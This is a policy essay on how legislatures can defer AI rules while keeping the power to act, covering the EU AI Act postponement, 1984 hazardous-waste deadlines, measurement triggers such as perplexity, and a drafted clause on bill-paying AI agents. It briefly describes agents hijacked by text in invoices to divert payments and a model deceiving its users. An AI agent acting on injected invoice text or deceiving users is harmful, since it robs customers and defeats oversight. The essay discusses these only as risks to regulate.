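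These are good reasons to avoid detailed early rules, but weaker reasons to avoid every rule. Europe's lawmakers got their rules wrong several times and corrected them each time, though this caused delay and confusion. When Mythos appeared, the Commission relied on the duties for general-purpose models that lawmakers had added late. Technical definitions and prescribed methods are usually the first parts of a law to go out of date. A power to inspect a model, or to suspend one temporarily with a court's review, depends much less on how engineers build models that year.

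Leicht accepts part of this. He opposed the ban on state laws and supports reporting duties, outside testing and whistleblower protection. These measures would also help governments notice when the technology changes, but he doubts they are enough, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to write a comprehensive law. He also doesn't think waiting for visible effects would solve the problem, because a small improvement could suddenly make models far more powerful and officials might learn of it too late.

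### A checklist for keeping the option open

Before deferring a rule, a legislature should be able to answer five questions about what it could do if the fix failed.

1. Does a law already authorise the action it would need? An official who could "probably find something" may lose in court or act against only one company. American courts expect Congress to authorise clearly any sweeping new power over a major industry. For models with published weights, Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path.

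2. Are there enough qualified people to use the power? Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the June order relies on existing budgets, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the new centre that is supposed to coordinate repairs to software flaws. Staff who can test a leading model are hard to hire in an emergency, which is why some people want governments to build this capacity first.

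3. Will the government see the danger in time? Under a voluntary system, a developer can decline to show its model, and a classified test of hacking will not reveal a model that deceives its users. Officials also need to know where models are in use. If they can't find the hospitals that run a faulty model, an order to switch it off won't protect the patients.

4. How long would it take to pass the rule and make companies comply? The June order took about eight weeks. SB 1047 took almost eight months to go from introduction to veto, and the EU AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. Congress required automatic train control within weeks of a fatal crash, but the railways needed another 12 years to finish installing it.

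5. Does the harm leave that much time? Zhipu's model appeared about five months after Mythos Preview, which was long enough for an executive order but too short for SB 1047 or the EU's law. A chatbot that gives poor financial advice may do its damage slowly enough for ordinary lawmaking. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the time runs out when the developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them.

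A legislature has to compare the answers to the last two questions. Suppose officials would need two months to confirm a danger, eight to pass a law and six to enforce it, while a rival could publish an equally dangerous model in five months. A legislature that waits for confirmation would be 11 months late even if nobody opposes the bill. It could still defer the detailed requirements, but it would first have to create the power to stop a release.

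## Writing a deferral that ends

Once lawmakers have decided to wait for a fix, and have made sure they can still act if it fails, they have to write the delay into law. The wording matters because, as in the data centre example, waiting is worthwhile only if the law takes effect when the delay ends. If lawmakers write that a duty starts "when suitable technology becomes available", a company that doesn't want to comply can always argue that the technology isn't suitable yet.

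A deferral clause should answer six questions:

1. Which fix is the legislature waiting for, and what test must it pass?
2. Who decides whether it has passed?
3. Which trigger, or observable event, would bring the duty into force early or make it unnecessary?
4. What is the backstop date, on which the duty applies even if the fix has not arrived?
5. Which duties apply in the meantime?
6. What happens if somebody misses a date?

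If the arrival of the fix is the only trigger in a deferral clause, the law stays the same even if the danger grows faster than expected. The clause also needs a trigger that starts the duty early in that case.

### The European postponement

The European Union had to answer most of these questions when it postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. These are stand-alone systems for sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices. Their makers must check training data, keep records and allow for human oversight, among other things. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for AI in products.

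Companies were expected to rely on harmonised standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The law presumes that a company complies if it follows such a standard. In May 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a timeline by the European Parliament's research service. By late October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

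In November 2025 the European Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to the readiness of this material (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Once the Commission decided that companies had enough support, which could be standards, the Commission's own technical specifications or guidelines, the duties would start six months later for stand-alone systems and 12 months later for products. Whatever the Commission decided, the duties would apply by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and by 2 August 2028 for products.

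National governments and the Parliament kept those two dates and dropped the trigger. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Ireland called fixed dates essential for legal certainty. Denmark agreed with them but wanted guidance at least six months before the rules applied. The Parliament also cited certainty when it backed fixed dates by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to its press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

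Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the original duties would have applied in August if the amendment had not passed in time. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

The rest of the Act went ahead:

| Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses of AI | February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
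| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and disclosing deepfakes | August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for products | 2 August 2028 |

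Banks, for example, welcomed the extra time for high-risk systems but still had to tell customers about chatbots from August, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

### Comparing the EU's deferral with the six questions

| Question | Commission's proposal | Law as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| What is the EU waiting for? | Standards or other support | Standards or other support |
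| Who judges whether it is ready? | The Commission | Nobody, because the dates are fixed |
| What is the trigger? | A Commission decision, then 6 or 12 months | None |
| What is the backstop? | 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The same dates |
| Which duties apply meanwhile? | Existing bans, transparency and general-purpose model duties | The same, plus new bans |
| What if the standards are late again? | The duties start anyway | The duties start anyway |

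Fixing the dates gave companies a date they could plan for. It removed the chance of an earlier start without allowing a later one, but the loss is probably small. For stand-alone systems, the trigger could have brought the duties forward only if the Commission had declared everything ready before 2 June 2027. By the previous October, the standards bodies had finished just one standard. The trigger was also weak, since the Commission would have judged its own work and could have counted guidelines as enough.

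The most serious flaw is an exemption for products already on sale. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a company that has lawfully sold one unit before the duties begin can keep selling the same model without meeting them unless it significantly changes the design. A firm that in November 2027 starts selling private employers a tool for ranking job applicants could still be selling the same version in 2035 without complying. Many software companies will lose the exemption because they redesign their products often, but the deferral never ends for those that don't.

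The law also does little to prevent another delay. Under its preamble, the Commission should have the supporting material ready "in due time", but it faces no penalty for being late. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, but still complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the postponement mainly gave Brussels more time.

The Commission also did not carry out an impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and left no options it could usefully compare. It estimated that the whole package, including measures unrelated to the delay, would save €297 million to €433 million. A legislature deciding on a deferral should compare the estimated savings with the expected harm during the extra months.

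The EU was waiting for standards, not for a technical fix, which limits what other legislatures can copy. A government can commission a standard, and if it doesn't arrive, companies can show that they comply in some other way. The European duties can therefore start in December 2027 with most of the standards missing, although compliance will cost more. A technical fix, by contrast, may not exist on the backstop date. If only the fix would satisfy the duty, the legislature would have to shut down the products or relax the duty. The duty that begins on that date should therefore be one that companies can meet with existing methods.

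### The hazardous waste bans of 1984

The US Congress once set a stricter kind of deadline after a regulator missed an earlier one. A 1976 law gave the Environmental Protection Agency 18 months to write its main rules on hazardous waste, and the agency took until May 1980. Meanwhile companies kept burying untreated chemicals that could leak into groundwater. In November 1984 Congress set a timetable for banning this. If the agency set a treatment standard for a type of waste in time, companies could bury that waste once they had treated it to the standard. If the agency missed the deadline, restrictions took effect automatically.

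| Type of waste | Deadline | If the agency missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | A ban on land disposal |
| Certain liquid wastes containing metals, cyanides or acids, among others | July 1987 | A ban on land disposal |
| First third of the other listed wastes | August 1988 | Landfill only at better-built sites, and only if no practical treatment existed |
| Second third | June 1989 | The same restriction |
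| Everything left | May 1990 | A ban on land disposal |

People called these provisions "hammers". The agency issued its solvent rule the day before the deadline and its final batch of standards on the day they were due. It did not finish every standard due in 1988 and 1989, and the milder restriction applied to the wastes still without standards until 1990.

The hammers changed what industry wanted from the regulator. A company that dislikes a rule gains from every month the standard is late under an ordinary deferral, but under the 1984 law, a company that wanted to keep using landfills needed the agency to finish the standard. Congress also limited the exceptions. The agency could delay a ban for up to two years if the country lacked treatment capacity, and could give an individual company a one-year extension, renewable once, if that company had signed a contract to build or obtain capacity.

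Treatment methods such as incineration already existed, so Congress was not relying on a future invention. Speed also had a drawback, since a federal appeals court struck down parts of the last rule in 1992. A hammer can bind an agency, but the legislature that created it can still remove it. The EU's original date of August 2026 was also a hammer, because the duties would have started then if nobody had acted, but lawmakers removed it six days beforehand. A default is more likely to survive if companies find it tolerable.

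### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock call their plan to prepare now and regulate later "radical optionality". It is radical because they think governments should spend almost without limit on preparation if AI might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

The least burdensome measure is to require companies to share information. Transparency rules make companies publish what they do about serious risks, while reporting rules let them give more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. The Biden administration proposed a reporting rule that, by one account, would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order it was based on.

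Employees are another source of information. California's SB 53 protects staff who disclose catastrophic risks only if their job is to assess, manage or address those risks. Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect anyone who tells the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company has broken no law. They note that releasing a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview without warning would probably have been legal.

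They also want governments to hire more experts than they need today. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and they think even that is far too little. Their suggestions include a reserve corps of people from industry whom the government could call in during an emergency.

Restrictive rules could come later through "if-then" commitments, which take effect only when a stated condition occurs. An agency should define which models these commitments cover, because a legislature can't update a definition quickly. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the base model behind a leading model.

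These measures do well in the adoption test, because they cost companies little and almost none of that is a sunk cost.

Libertarian critics object that a government equipped to regulate will find reasons to do so. Winter and Bullock accept that officials could abuse new powers, but they expect elected politicians to oversee them, and they argue that hiring experts and collecting reports give officials few ways to do damage. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) adds that companies might prefer a competent regulator if the public suddenly demands action.

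Someone more worried about AI could reply that a report does not stop an accident. Bullock concedes that the approach does not go far enough for people who are confident that restrictive rules would do more good than harm, but says it still beats the status quo. It does, but it doesn't help a country that learns of a danger in time and has no power to stop a release. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers off their list because governments can misuse them, and they cite the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A narrow power to suspend a release, with quick court review, would fill the gap with less risk of misuse.

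Their approach also leaves open when the government should use what it has built. "When it becomes clear that regulation is needed" is as indefinite as "when suitable technology becomes available". The officials who decide may also not be independent. One reader of Bullock's article pointed to a Supreme Court ruling of 29 June 2026, after which the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. The reader thought this would make it much harder to build an expert staff there.

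### Choosing a trigger

AI companies have already written triggers into their own safety policies. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for progress accelerated by AI, which applies if the company observes or expects the speed-up. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

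METR, which had estimated a twofold speed-up earlier that month, also said in a separate review that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A company and an outside evaluator can therefore disagree about how close a threshold is, even when both have seen internal data.

A trigger based on expected progress can take effect sooner, but nobody can check an expectation the way they can check a measurement. People can also dispute whether a measurement meets the trigger. Suppose a law imposed a duty once AI had made progress 1.5 times as fast. METR's central estimate is above that threshold, but the bottom of its range, 1.3, is below it. The law would have to specify whether the central estimate is enough. If acting late is much worse than acting early, the law could use the top of the range instead.

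The choice of measure caused a wider dispute that month. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these losses are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

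Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said companies should adopt common limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of OpenAI's founders, called for companies to agree on such limits and require safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

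Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic with the company's own figures and several objections. Perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, and leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches it to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. Limiting perplexity alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could be more dangerous. The companies' perplexity scores also can't be compared, because each company tests its models on its own private code.

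A perplexity limit could leave a large gap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with published weights and found that, at the same perplexity, they still improved about half as fast as the best open models did overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed perplexity limit would still bring about a year's worth of ordinary progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it would hold for them, especially if a limit led them to put all their effort into other methods.

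Perplexity can still be useful as one measure among several. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls it a good candidate for that role and quotes a METR employee who thinks it is much better than counting computing power, since companies keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. A regulator could make scores comparable by testing every model on the same secret text. It could impose a duty when either the perplexity or the finished model's test results crossed a set threshold, so that a company could not avoid the duty by improving its models in a way that one measure misses.

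Somebody outside the company also has to do the measuring. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its own risk staff. This would be an improvement, but a company that offers access can withdraw it. Anthropic dropped the question of computing power halfway through METR's earlier assessment. A law that depends on such figures should give the evaluators a right to them.

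### A worked clause

Suppose a legislature passes the invented law on AI agents that pay bills on 1 January 2027. Companies could reduce the danger of hijacking now by building a separate control system around each agent, but this would be expensive, and they could not recover the money if a hijack-proof model arrived. The legislature defers that requirement for two years:

> 1. From 1 January 2029, a company may offer an agent that pays bills only if the agent has passed the hijack test or runs inside a control system that stops text in an invoice from changing whom the agent pays.
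>
> 2. In the hijack test, testers chosen by the regulator, who know how the agent's defences work, attack it in 3,000 different payment tasks, with up to 100 attempts at each. The agent passes if they never divert any money.
>
> 3. The regulator must publish each result within 60 days. A pass takes effect when published and lapses after a year or when the company changes the underlying model.
>
> 4. Section 1 applies early, 90 days after the regulator finds that thieves have taken more than $5 million through hijacked agents within a year, or that agents pay more than 10% of the country's invoices by value.
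>
> 5. From 1 April 2027, a person must approve any payment above $1,000 to an account that the customer has not paid before. Companies must report every successful hijacking within 72 hours and the total value of their agents' payments every quarter. They may not punish an employee who reports a danger to the regulator.
>
> 6. Section 1 covers agents already on sale.
>
> 7. Only the legislature may postpone section 1. It may do so once, by no more than six months, after the regulator has published a new forecast of the fix.

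Only the control system needs to be delayed. The approvals and reports in section 5 have little sunk cost, so the prospect of a fix is no reason to put them off. Thieves could still steal many small amounts, so section 4 counts total losses. Its other trigger, the share of invoices, would start the duty before businesses depend so heavily on unprotected agents that no one could interrupt those agents.

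If testers attacked the system in 3,000 tasks and never succeeded, the regulator could be about 95% sure, by the rule of three, that real attackers would succeed in fewer than one task in 1,000, provided the tasks resemble real ones and the testers are as skilled as real attackers. Experts doubt that anyone will ever stop prompt injection completely, so section 1 lets a company comply without passing the test.

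If a control system takes a year to build, companies have to start by January 2028, so a two-year deferral gives them only one year to see whether a fix will spare them the expense. Laplace's rule gave a 17% chance of a complete fix for prompt injection within one year and a 29% chance within two. Legislators who voted for the deferral because of the 29% figure would be overestimating the chance of a fix before companies have to start building.

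The early trigger also has a lag. If the regulator takes two months to confirm the losses and companies then get 90 days' notice, five months will pass before the duty applies. At the 2% monthly hazard in the original invoice example, the chance of a serious hijacking in that time is about 10%. The approval rule should lower that risk. Requiring companies to file construction plans in advance could make a shorter notice period practical.

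A later legislature can always repeal section 7, but the section makes the added risk of an extension harder to ignore. At the same 2% hazard, six more months would raise the chance of at least one serious hijacking during the deferral from 38% to 45%.

### Signs that a deferral is going wrong

Companies' spending is often better evidence of their expectations than their public statements. If none of them has started building a control system by early 2028, either they are confident about the fix or they expect another extension. The regulator can ask to see the test results that justify such confidence. If there are none, the regulator should tell the legislature while there is still time to build the control systems.

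The regulator may be behind too. The EU postponed its rules partly because standards were late, but also because member states had been slow to set up the authorities to enforce them. If the invented regulator has hired no testers by mid-2027, nobody will be able to pass the hijack test even if the fix works.

Another warning sign is that the industry starts describing the fix differently. An industry that promised a "hijack-proof" design in 2027 may, a year later, promise a "hijack-resistant" one and ask for an easier test. The new design might be good enough, but it isn't what the legislature agreed to wait for, so the legislature should decide again. A missed date should also lower the estimated chance that the fix will arrive in the next year, so an extension request that repeats the old estimate with a later date is incomplete.

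If agents are making twice as many payments and companies report no hijackings, the defences may have improved or the companies may have stopped looking. The regulator could compare the reports with banks' fraud records.

Extensions granted at the last minute penalise the companies that prepared, as the appeals court warned in the Clean Air Act case. A company that had already built its control system when the deadline was extended will be less likely to prepare for the next one, and if enough companies do the same, few will be ready when it comes.
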